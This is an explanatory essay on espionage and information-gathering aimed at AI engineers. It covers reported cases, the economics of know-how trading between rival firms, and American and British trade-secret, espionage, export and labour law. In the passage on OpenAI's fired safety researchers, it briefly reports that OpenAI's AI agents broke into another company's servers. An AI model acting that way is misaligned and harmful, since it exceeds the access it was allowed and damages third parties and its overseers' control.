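The best-known AI case of the year involves a hidden audio recorder rather than conversational elicitation. The Department of Justice announced on 13 October, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), that it had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped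 in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans.

These are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. By 3 December he was free on a $1 million bond and prosecutors were asking a judge to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

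If the charge is true, Alfozan was eavesdropping, but part of the story does involve conversation. A Saudi royal was in regular contact with him and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A job offer is not evidence of spying, and Bhutia points out in *Espionage Comes For AI* that Alfozan's Saudi connections do not prove that he acted for a government.

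Bhutia calls this the first publicly recorded case of someone caught spying inside a prominent AI company, though that depends on whether Google counts as one. Two criminal cases involve Google, both about files rather than conversations. In 2024 the Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors have also charged three other Silicon Valley engineers, whom they accuse of conspiring to take trade secrets from Google and other companies and of moving confidential data to places that included Iran (Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*).

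OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers is closer to the subject because it concerns what employees may tell outsiders. On 1 October, the company told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but it did not publicly say what the information was. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report from the following week carried by ABC News, names them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni and includes their side.

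Korbak said he had been told he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers said in their letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure AI models can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers believe OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety, while OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

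According to Korbak, the dispute involved communication with outsiders, but the public statements do not establish whether the disputed exchanges were spoken or written. Neither side has said that anyone tricked the researchers into revealing something. METR's role was open, and it was there to ask questions.

Other reports describe different methods. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more to do so. Foreign services also use romantic approaches and fake job interviews. According to Bhutia, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said on a podcast that he was 90% certain China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. He may be right, but he was giving an opinion about insiders rather than reporting something he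 saw.

None of these cases involves a stranger questioning an engineer at a machine-learning conference or party.

### Why a lack of cases proves little

How reassuring this is depends on how often such an approach would become public. If each approach has a probability *d* of leading to a public case, the chance of seeing no public case after *n* approaches is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The numbers below are invented to show how much this chance depends on *d*.

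| Approaches at AI events | No public case if 1 in 10 comes out | If 1 in 100 comes out | If 1 in 1,000 comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.004% | 37% |

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there have been 100 approaches or none, and no cases have become public. If one in ten approaches becomes public, he should be almost certain that there have been none. If one in 1,000 does, he should lower his estimate for 100 approaches only slightly, from 50% to about 47.5%.

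The lower rate seems more realistic. Many targets would notice nothing, and those who did might be too embarrassed to tell their employers. Companies have little reason to announce that an employee talked too much, and there may be nothing to prosecute. In Lee's case, even with a confession and wiretaps, the Navy preferred to keep the radar work out of court. AI companies are now looking harder for spies, and Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence services to watch for internal risks. But monitoring computers and offices won't pick up a remark made at a party elsewhere.

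Cases may also be rare because spies have had easier options. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted places. An intelligence service that already had an insider with that kind of access would learn little from a party, although it might still go to one to look for another recruit.

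The same table also rules out arguing that nobody has caught these elicitors because they are so good, since a party without any elicitors would produce no cases either. Better evidence would have to come from the companies. If they pooled reports of odd conversations, as defence contractors do through DCSA, they might at least notice, for example, that the same investor had asked people at four companies how many times they repeat their mathematics data.

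## What is lost if researchers stop talking across organisations?

Most strangers who ask an engineer about her work at a conference have ordinary reasons, and some of them know things she needs. If she stops answering their questions, they will probably stop answering hers. This loss is harder to see than the harm from a leak, because it consists mostly of ideas that people would have had if they had kept talking.

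### Why do rivals help each other?

Engineers sometimes tell competitors things their employers regard as secret, and in some industries the employers approve. Economists call this know-how trading, the informal exchange of technical knowledge between employees of different, often rival, organisations. According to *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988), it often begins at conferences, where engineers meet and each makes a private list of who knows what. When one of them later has a problem that no publication covers, he phones somebody on his list, who may work for a competitor.

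When a counterpart at another company asks a researcher for help, she considers how much the answer matters to her own company. If it is vital, she refuses. If it is merely useful, and he seems likely to know something she will need one day, she helps him, perhaps even by running a simulation. Neither of them keeps a record of favours, but he feels that he owes her one. An elicitor who uses quid pro quo exploits the same feeling.

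Von Hippel studied American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, at the four largest companies and six others he picked at random. All ten companies traded know-how, some with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers without charge, or sent their own people to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment. The managers knew what they were giving away and expected something in return; at Bayou Steel, how much they shared depended on "what the other guy knows".

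He also asked each company whether it knew of any that behaved differently, which led him to Quanex. Quanex did not trade and allowed no plant visits. It told him it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of them disagreed.

Von Hippel explains the difference with algebra. Let *R* be the profit a company makes from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and let *D* be the extra profit it makes if the rival doesn't have it. Suppose two companies each have one secret. If they swap, each earns 2*R*. If they don't, each earns *R* + *D*. Swapping therefore pays when *R* is larger than *D*. A company that took the other's secret and gave nothing back would earn more, 2*R* + *D*, but this would probably work only once.

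He thinks *D* is small for most know-how, because a competent engineer could work out the answer herself with enough time and money. *D* grows when time is short. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they traded know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract approached, and resumed once the contract was awarded. For an AI company, the equivalent is a rival about to begin a large training run.

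He relied on what managers told him about their own companies, and he could not check how much they really traded. The habit also varies by industry. In pilot interviews he found it common in aerospace and among makers of waferboard, a wood product like plywood, but rare or absent among companies that make parts from powdered metal.

### An honest conversation between competitors

Economists also have a model of why two people from rival companies who meet once, at a party, would tell each other the truth without the prospect of future favours. In this model, each person's next idea depends on hearing the other's last one.

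Call the two people Ana and Ben. Ana has an idea that would cut her company's costs. She can tell Ben, keep quiet or tell him something false. Ben can improve on the idea only if she tells him the truth. He then has a certain chance of thinking of an improvement, which he can tell her or keep to himself. If he tells her, she has the same chance of improving on that, and so on until one of them runs out of ideas.

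Sharing ideas costs the two companies profit because they have some customers in common. If both have the same ideas, they compete for those customers until neither profits from them, and each makes money only from the customers that the other doesn't serve.

Suppose each company's customers would pay $100 million for a product that costs $100 million to make, so neither company makes a profit yet. Ana's idea would save $20 million. Each later idea would save 80% as much as the one before, so the next would save another $16 million, and the one after that $12.8 million. There is a 50% chance that either of them can improve on the other's latest idea.

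If Ana keeps quiet, her company earns $20 million, because Ben's has no savings with which to undercut it. If she tells Ben and both are honest from then on, there is a 50% chance that the conversation ends with her idea, a 25% chance that it ends with the second, a 12.5% chance that it ends with the third, and so on. The average saving is

0.5 × $20m + 0.25 × $36m + 0.125 × $48.8m + … = $33.3m.

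Both companies get this saving, but Ana's profits from it only on customers that Ben's company doesn't serve.

| Customers in common | Ana's company earns if she shares | If she keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $26.7m | $20m |
| 40% | $20m | $20m |
| 60% | $13.3m | $20m |

In general, an honest conversation can continue as long as the chance of a reply, multiplied by the relative value of the next idea, is at least the share of customers in common. Here that product is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If more than 40% of customers are shared, Ana gains more by keeping the idea than she can expect from a reply.

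Ana would gain no more by lying than by staying silent, because Ben can't improve on a false idea. But if his next idea did not depend on hers, she would do best to mislead him, because she would still hear his ideas and he would find out about the lie only after the party. He would have the same reason to lie to her, so neither could trust what the other said.

Suppose Ben later meets Carla, and Ana's and Carla's companies each share 30% of their customers with his. If his conversation with Ana produced only one idea, he is better off telling Carla, because she may improve on it. If it produced two, he is better off keeping quiet, because he would have to give away both in the hope of getting a third. Rough ideas therefore spread further than well-developed ones.

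Two leading AI companies sell similar models to many of the same customers, so by this reasoning their engineers should tell each other little about their training methods. An engineer and a university researcher hardly compete, so talking is worthwhile for them even when a useful reply is unlikely.

Exaggerated fear of elicitors could stop useful conversations. Suppose, in the same example, that one in every 200 people Ana might talk to would take her idea back to a rival and give her nothing. The overlap up to which sharing benefits her company would fall only from 40% to 39.9%. If an alarming talk convinced her that one in four were elicitors, she would lower her limit to 33% and keep quiet with some people even though talking to them would have benefited her company.

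The model treats Ana as if she were her company. A real engineer enjoys the conversation, while her employer bears most of the loss from a leak. Von Hippel suggests that engineers may also help people at rival companies to improve their own chances of being hired there, though he adds that nobody wants to hire someone who betrays secrets.

### When the saloons closed

It is hard to measure how much informal conversation contributes to invention, because inventive people seek out one another's company and might invent just as much without it. *Bar Talk* (Andrews, 2021) addresses this problem by studying alcohol prohibition in the United States, when governments closed the bars where many inventors met.

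In the early 20th century, one state after another banned alcohol. Some counties had already closed their saloons, so the state ban changed little there. In the others, it closed the places where craftsmen drank and talked after work. Some saloons served particular trades and had names like "Mechanics' Exchange". Andrews compared patent counts in the two groups before and after the bans. He used only counties whose own alcohol laws had been stable for years, to reduce the risk that a change in local attitudes had affected both drinking and inventing.

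Patenting fell by 8–18% in the counties that lost their saloons, relative to counties that had none. In a 2023 research brief for the Cato Institute, based on a later version of the study, Andrews puts the drop at 13–35%. The size evidently depends on choices about data and methods, but in both versions patenting fell, then recovered within about six years as people found new places to meet.

Several of his checks support the idea that lost conversation was the cause. Patenting did not fall in states where voters rejected a ban, or after states began teaching schoolchildren about the harms of alcohol. It hardly fell among women, who rarely went to saloons. It fell more in counties that previously had more bartenders per person, and less in counties with more barbershops and other places to talk.

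The two versions report different effects on partnerships. In the 2021 draft, experienced inventors worked less with old partners and more with new ones, whereas in the 2023 brief they kept their old partners and struggled to find new ones. The later account fits better with the idea that people meet new collaborators in bars, but a result that reverses between versions is weak evidence.

Many of these inventors were machinists and carpenters, who could turn a remark heard over a beer into a patent within months. AI engineers have colleagues, research papers and online forums that a carpenter in 1910 lacked. Closing a saloon also ended all the conversations in it, while an engineer who avoids a few subjects can still talk about everything else. The loss from ordinary caution is therefore likely to be well below Andrews's percentages.

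### Phones in Silicon Valley and a storm in New Orleans

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) studied modern technology companies in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, using smartphone location data. They linked about 51,500 phones to patent-filing companies' offices within 50 miles of Stanford University, and estimated how often people from different offices were in the same place at the same time. They then counted how often the companies cited one another's inventions in their patent applications.

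Companies whose staff met more often cited each other more. But people arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so the interest could have come before the meeting. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at how often the staff of neighbouring businesses met. Suppose a chip designer has its office next to a dentist's, and a software company across town is next to a bakery. If the dentist's staff often run into the bakery's staff, it is probably because they use the same roads or lunch places. The chip designers and programmers would then meet by chance more often too, whether or not they wanted to learn from one another. The researchers used only neighbours from industries that neither cited nor supplied each other, and left out meetings within five kilometres of either office.

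They estimate that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings would reduce citations between these offices by about 8%. If the effect is proportional, skipping one in 20 outside meetings would reduce citations by about 1.6%. Their estimates were the same whether the neighbours' meetings were during working hours or at other times, and they interpret this as evidence that chance encounters matter.

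Location data can't prove that two people in the same café spoke, and a citation can't establish that one company learned a secret from another or that the meeting improved the citing company's invention. Atkin and colleagues also warn that the effect may be smaller elsewhere, because Silicon Valley is known for this kind of contact.

In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 start-ups in a shared workspace where companies did not choose their own offices. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it, and this effect faded quickly with distance, even within the building.

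Conferences bring together people who would otherwise be much further apart. In August 2012, about 6,000 people were due in New Orleans for the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association. Hurricane Isaac reached the region first, and the association cancelled the meeting the day before it was due to start (Williams, 2012, *Hurricane crashes APSA conference*). Because the storm had nothing to do with anyone's research plans, the cancellation was close to a random test of what a conference contributes.

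Three economists later estimated that the cancellation prevented 76 papers from being written, according to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017). That is about one paper for every 79 people expected to attend. The estimate doesn't measure how good those papers would have been or what the researchers did with the time instead. Political scientists also have few trade secrets to protect, so they can say more to a stranger than an AI engineer can.

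### The San Diego papers

In August 1982, the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held a conference in San Diego on laser communications, infrared optics and other subjects. The evening before it opened, the US Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some talks might break export rules, under which telling a foreigner something technical can count as an export. *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983), a report in the magazine Physics Today, describes how Defense Department officials then called speakers one at a time to a hotel room and asked whether the department had paid for their work and whether they had cleared their papers with it.

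An engineer from an industrial laboratory said officials never asked him to withdraw his presentations, but he thought about the penalties and "was scared enough to pull them." This is a chilling effect, the loss of legitimate speech or collaboration because people fear breaking a rule or attracting suspicion.

Physics Today counted more than 150 withdrawn papers out of 626. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, a Chicago Tribune article (Ackland and Atlas, 1982), gave the figure as more than 90 out of about 500. None of the work was classified. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop two papers, although he said everything in them came from published literature or his own team's experiment, and his university required all research to be open.

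The Defense Department had a case, since four Russians were attending and officials argued that the papers could help with the design of weapons and other military equipment. Stephen Bryen, a senior official there, said "a significant security disaster was averted". The department also complained that many authors had submitted their papers only two or three weeks before the conference. But by early 1983, many of the withdrawn papers looked likely to be cleared and published in the proceedings.

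The caution spread to other meetings. Organisers of a conference in New Orleans in February 1983 had arranged for three experts to give unclassified talks on military uses of optical fibres. The Army called one of the papers "sensitive", and its author, an Army scientist, withdrew it. The other speakers then withdrew theirs, and the organisers cancelled the session. In the conference's exhibition hall, Hughes Aircraft displayed a fibre-optic guidance system that could be used in an anti-tank missile, and the Army did not complain.

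### Security by accomplishment

In October 1982, a National Academies panel of American scientists and engineers published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, its advice on how much scientific communication the government should restrict. It is better known as the Corson report, after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But it saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The Soviets gained more by buying equipment, spying and obtaining goods through other countries. The panel added that the lack of documented cases did not mean the Soviets weren't trying.

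The panel also considered the harm restrictions could do. Scientists who can't see one another's work repeat mistakes that a critic would have caught, and the best students avoid fields where they can't publish. In the early 1950s, American researchers freely shared what they knew about the transistor, and the panel thought this had given the country's electronics and computer industries an extraordinary boost. It recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by inventing faster rather than hiding more.

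The National Academies panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly and soon finds practical uses.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally good controls.

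AI training methods would easily meet the first condition and arguably the second. A method that a Chinese company had already worked out would fail the fourth. However, the panel was writing about universities and did not argue that companies should give up their trade secrets.

Some of its reasoning supports a relaxed view of conference conversation. The panel worried most about practical know-how, such as the steps needed to manufacture a chip. It believed that people rarely pass this on in brief conversations, and that a visitor would need to work alongside the researchers for a long time to learn it. An AI engineer's practical skills are probably just as hard to pick up, but a remark like "six on the maths" is not. The panel also noted that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, because other countries that know this can confidently start work on their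 own.

The argument for accomplishment also depended on a slow opponent. The panel thought that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and that secrecy within the Soviet system slowed the spread of new science to them. American institutions could therefore share an idea and still use it first. An AI company whose closest competitors are only a few months behind cannot count on being first to use an idea it has shared.

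In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which adopted much of the panel's approach. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The government would leave these results unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security required control, it would classify the work. The directive was meant to give researchers a clearer rule than they had in San Diego, where unclassified papers were suddenly forbidden. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that the policy still applied.

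NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research excludes research that companies keep secret for commercial reasons. So although a university researcher can usually discuss her federally funded results, the directive doesn't give an engineer at an AI company the same freedom.

### Fear after the China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft linked to China. Many of its cases against university scientists alleged undisclosed Chinese funding or appointments rather than theft of secrets. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

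Yu Xie and colleagues (*Caught in the Crossfire*, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities during the last months of the China Initiative and just after it ended. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and about six in ten had thought of leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them.

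Frightened people may have been more willing to answer such a survey, so the true shares could be lower. Xie and colleagues also had no comparable survey from before 2018, and the pandemic had increased hostility towards Asian Americans, which could also have made people feel unsafe. Still, very few respondents can have faced charges themselves, so most of the fear must have come from seeing what happened to others.

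Studies of scientists' output suggest that the fear harmed research. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, examined American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with people in China became less productive than those whose foreign partners were elsewhere, especially after accounting for the quality of publications. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that the average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. If the aim was to slow Chinese science, this may count as a success, but American scientists' work suffered too.

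These studies measured the effects of prosecutions and investigations, which can end a career. A half-hour briefing on how to handle probing questions from strangers is far milder, so the studies' percentages don't apply to it. But fear could spread in a similar way. If a company's warnings mostly mention China, its employees of Chinese descent may reasonably wonder whether their colleagues now see them as suspects, and may stop going to the dinners where other researchers find collaborators.

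### When the field gains and a company loses

Most of these studies measure the combined benefit to everyone. If one craftsman heard another's idea in a saloon and patented it, Andrews's figures would show a gain of one patent, even if the idea's originator objected.

One of the minimills von Hippel studied had a rolling technique that let it make a shape no other minimill could make, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. For comparison, a ton of wire rod, a typical minimill product, cost about $284 to make in 1981. The company kept the technique secret for several years, until its production staff apparently explained it to a competitor at a meeting of the Bar Mill Association. The sales department was furious, though the company's customers probably got a better price.

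The production staff may not have known what the technique was worth. Von Hippel argues that engineers usually judge such things well, because mistakes over small favours balance out. They don't balance out if a single answer is worth as much as all the favours a company will receive that year. Experts told him that oil and chemical companies, whose know-how is often very valuable, may sell or license it formally instead of trading it by telephone.

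Companies can also innovate while keeping secrets. The leading AI companies now publish much less about how they build their best models, and the models have kept improving quickly. This doesn't prove that secrecy is harmless, because nobody knows how fast progress would have been with more openness. Researchers also change jobs and talk at parties, so more information has always left these companies than they publish.

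Openness seems to have helped one steel company in the 1920s, however. *Open versus closed innovation* compares how Armco and Columbia Steel tried to build the first continuous mill for rolling wide strips of steel. Armco worked in secret and was less successful. Columbia cooperated with equipment suppliers, took independent advice and made the breakthroughs. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and Columbia was open mainly with its suppliers and advisers, whom an AI company could ask to sign a confidentiality agreement.

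Some information is worth more to a company when its rivals have it too. Von Hippel's examples include technical standards and safety hazards, such as dioxin in the chemical industry. If one AI company discovers that a common training method makes models deceive their users, it has good reason to tell its competitors, because a scandal at any of them could lead to new laws and lost customers for the whole industry.

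Some researchers also lose more than others when these conversations stop. An engineer at a large AI company still has hundreds of colleagues who know about unpublished work and can criticise hers. A doctoral student at a small university may have only two or three. As the companies publish less, a conversation at a poster session may be her only way to learn that somebody has already tried her idea and failed.

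## What does the law say about asking and answering?

Asking someone from a rival company about her work is usually legal, even if the asker hopes to learn something useful. Under American law, liability depends mainly on whether the answer was a trade secret, how the asker got it, and what he knew about it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court for trade secret misappropriation. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person misappropriates a trade secret if they acquire it and know, or have reason to know, that someone used "improper means" to get it. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. Reverse engineering, independent derivation, and other lawful means of acquiring the information are allowed.

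If the man at the party who complained about his mathematics data really worked for a rival, his story about a small start-up was a misrepresentation, and the engineer might have said nothing had she known. The case is less clear if he named his real employer and lied only about his data. She did not believe his claim that repetition was useless, and she told him about the six passes to correct it. He could argue that the lie had not deceived her about anything important. Her company could reply that it had, because she believed he had made an expensive mistake and wanted to help him. The Act does not define misrepresentation, so a court would have to decide between these arguments.

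If he didn't lie, the company would probably have to prove that he induced her to break her duty of secrecy. That is difficult when he only offered a compliment or asked a beginner's question.

A proven lie may not be enough either. The deception in *Smash Franchise Partners, LLC v. Kanda Holdings, Inc* (Laster, 2020) lasted much longer. Todd Perri had asked about buying a franchise in a business that crushes rubbish inside customers' dumpsters. He then decided to start a competing company, but kept pretending to be a buyer so that he could listen to calls with the founder and existing franchisees. He twice signed up to visit the head office and cancelled, saying the first time that his dog was sick. He listened to about ten hours of calls in total.

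In a preliminary ruling before any trial, Laster, a Delaware judge, called this "disingenuous and underhanded". But he thought the trade-secret claim would probably fail, because most of the information was public or fairly obvious and the company had done little to protect the rest. He thought the fraud claim was likely to succeed, though perhaps only for nominal damages.

### A presentation at a job interview

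The most relevant AI case concerns a job interview, not a social event. Xuechen Li worked on reinforcement learning and post-training at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. While OpenAI was recruiting him, he gave its engineers a presentation about a past project. xAI argued that asking for such a presentation was the same as asking for xAI's secrets.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in her June 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their work and that xAI had alleged nothing to suggest that OpenAI wanted the confidential parts. According to xAI, the first page of Li's slides included the word "confidential". The judge answered that Li might never have displayed that page, that the interviewers could have thought the word referred to his agreement to keep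 the recruitment quiet, and that confidential information is not always a trade secret.

She also held that acquiring a secret takes active conduct, so passively receiving one does not count. This distinction helps an honestly curious person more than an elicitor, who has acted to get the secret. A man who complains about his own data and happens to hear a rival's number has arguably only received it. His company may still be liable if he passes the number to his team, because the Act also covers using or disclosing a secret that one has reason to know came from a person with a duty to keep it.

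The ruling may be overturned. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Apple is also suing OpenAI, alleging that former Apple employees at OpenAI used job interviews with Apple staff to gain inside knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that in October a judge allowed Apple to question three people and obtain some records early, without deciding whether the allegations are true. Later that month, OpenAI also had to supply details of its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

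xAI never got that far. It had asked to pause its case for six months while it gathered evidence in other litigation, and Lin refused because a company should investigate before it sues. A company whose engineer talked too much at a party would have the same problem, since it may not know what she said, let alone what the listener knew.

### When is it a crime?

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal offences. The more serious, in the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage*, covers anyone who knowingly obtains a trade secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception", intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The other covers ordinary commercial theft. *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Doyle, 2013) explains that a commercial thief must know that he will injure the owner and benefit someone else. For economic espionage,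 the intention to benefit the foreign state is enough.

An attempt is also a crime, as in Yanjun Xu's case, so the person who asked can be guilty even if the engineer refuses to answer. "Artifice" might cover a staged conversation that contains no lies. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the elicitor knowingly sought a trade secret, and a friendly chat provides little evidence of that.

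The Act covers conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if somebody did something in the United States to further the offence. A foreign officer who first meets an engineer at NeurIPS in Sydney, and did nothing in the United States to prepare, may not be covered.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 is stricter about foreign states. A person commits an offence if he obtains a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power, or to benefit one, when he knows or ought to know that he is not authorised to, even if he deceives no one. The Act's definition of a trade secret also covers information that its owner could reasonably be expected to guard, whether or not the owner does. A foreign agent who learns a trade secret by asking an honest question could therefore be committing a crime in London but not in San Francisco. The offence does not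 apply to a rival with no foreign state behind it.

### What does the engineer owe her employer?

An engineer who reveals a secret has probably broken her employment contract, even if the listener tricked her. The contract usually also covers confidential information that is not valuable enough to be a trade secret. She is very unlikely to have committed a crime, because someone who lets a secret slip lacks the necessary intent.

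An employee does not have to keep quiet about everything she has learned at work. Courts distinguish her employer's secrets from her general skills, which she can use anywhere. For example, recognizing from the wobble in a graph that a training run is about to fail is a general skill, but the finding that six passes over the company's mathematics data still helped is a secret the company paid to discover.

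Many things fall between the two. If she spent last spring finding out that a promising method doesn't work, she can hardly forget that when she changes jobs. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't stop her from taking the new job. The judge can set conditions on it, but they must be based on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, and "not merely on the information the person knows".

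### When a conversation ends a secret

A company that tells its secret to people with no duty to keep it can lose its rights to that secret. Gibbons (2005) held in *BDT Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International Inc* that BDT, a maker of paper-handling equipment for printers, had given up its rights by showing its technology to Hewlett Packard and Tektronix under agreements that protected only those two companies' secrets.

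*Convolve v. Compaq* (O'Malley, 2013) dealt with secrets that Convolve disclosed at meetings. The company had a method for making hard drives both quick and quiet, and hoped to license it to Compaq and Seagate. Its agreement with Seagate protected spoken information only if Convolve called it confidential at the time and confirmed this in writing within 20 days. After the first meeting, in October 1998, the companies confirmed in writing that the agreement covered what they had said. After two more presentations in 1999, Convolve sent Seagate the slides from one and a letter about the other, but never wrote that the contents were confidential.

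The companies never made a deal, and Convolve sued. A Seagate employee testified that he had thought everything was confidential. O'Malley, a federal appeals judge, held that his belief didn't matter because the agreement set the rules. Convolve had not followed them, so seven of its alleged secrets lost any protection they might have had.

Other judges have been more lenient toward companies that shared secrets without a written agreement. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026) describes a ruling that "implicit business expectations" may be enough to protect what a start-up tells investors. Someone hearing a pitch in an investor's office has more reason to expect secrecy than a guest at a social event.

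In these cases, the owner chose to disclose the information. But an engineer at a party has no authority to give away her company's secret, and telling one listener doesn't make it generally known. The company may also be able to stop the listener from using it. The Act covers a person who learned a secret by accident or mistake, provided he finds this out before he has materially changed his position, for example by spending heavily on a training run that depends on it. If he innocently heard the number on Saturday, a lawyer's letter on Monday might therefore be enough to restrain him, though the engineer would first have to realise what she had said and report it. If he has already posted it online and the whole field has read it, it is no longer a secret.

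### Reasonable measures

Laster thought the dumpster company had probably not taken the reasonable measures that a trade secret requires. It used the same video link for every call, with no password. An employee was supposed to check who had joined, but never did. Of the 114 people on the calls Perri attended, 20 either had not signed a confidentiality agreement or could not be identified.

A missing confidentiality label can matter too. IP Update's *Patent disclosure erases trade secret protection* describes how a federal appeals court overturned a jury's trade-secret verdict. One of the supposed secrets was a list of surgical instruments that the plaintiffs had emailed to the defendants without marking it confidential.

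If an AI company encrypts its files but never tells engineers what they should not discuss, a defendant can question whether the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The Act doesn't mention training, and a company could win without it, since the measures don't have to be perfect. But a short course costs little, and the company can use the attendance list as evidence of its efforts.

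This gives employers a legal reason to train staff even if the training prevents no leaks, and to run a dull annual course just to record who attended.

### Can talking be an export?

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, telling a foreign person about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. American citizens, permanent residents and people with asylum are not foreign persons under these rules. Whether the speaker needs a licence depends on the technology and the listener's country, and for most technology and most countries she doesn't need one.

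Two exclusions matter to researchers. One covers published information, including what a speaker presents at a conference open to the interested public. The other covers fundamental research, which the regulations define much as NSDD-189 did, so it leaves out work that a company keeps secret. Neither exclusion has a special test for AI. A university researcher can therefore talk to a foreign colleague over dinner about a paper she is free to publish. A company engineer can discuss what her employer has published, but "six on the maths" falls under neither exclusion. The number would become published information if her employer let her present it in an open conference talk, but not if she told one foreign guest at a private party.

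A remark that falls outside the exclusions doesn't necessarily need a licence. Controls related to AI have focused on advanced chips and the know-how for making them, so an engineer who designs chips has more to worry about than one who chooses training data. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but that May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. These rules change often, and an engineer with doubts can ask her company's export lawyer.

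### What can an employer not forbid?

The National Labor Relations Act protects the right of most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, to discuss pay and working conditions with one another and, when seeking to improve them, with outsiders. California law also forbids employers to ban such talk. This protected talk can reveal information an elicitor wants. For example, an employee who complains that "nobody's taking leave in March" is talking about working conditions, but the remark could also hint at a launch date. A company can tell staff not to reveal a launch date, but a rule against ever complaining about their hours would be hard to defend legally.

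The exceptions in *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90* also protect a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements with employees. If an employer doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under that chapter.

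In 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted its workers from speaking about the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's NDAs*. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* describes one allegation, that employees had to promise not to criticise the company, with no exception for what they told the SEC. The SEC's rules forbid agreements that obstruct people from reporting to it.

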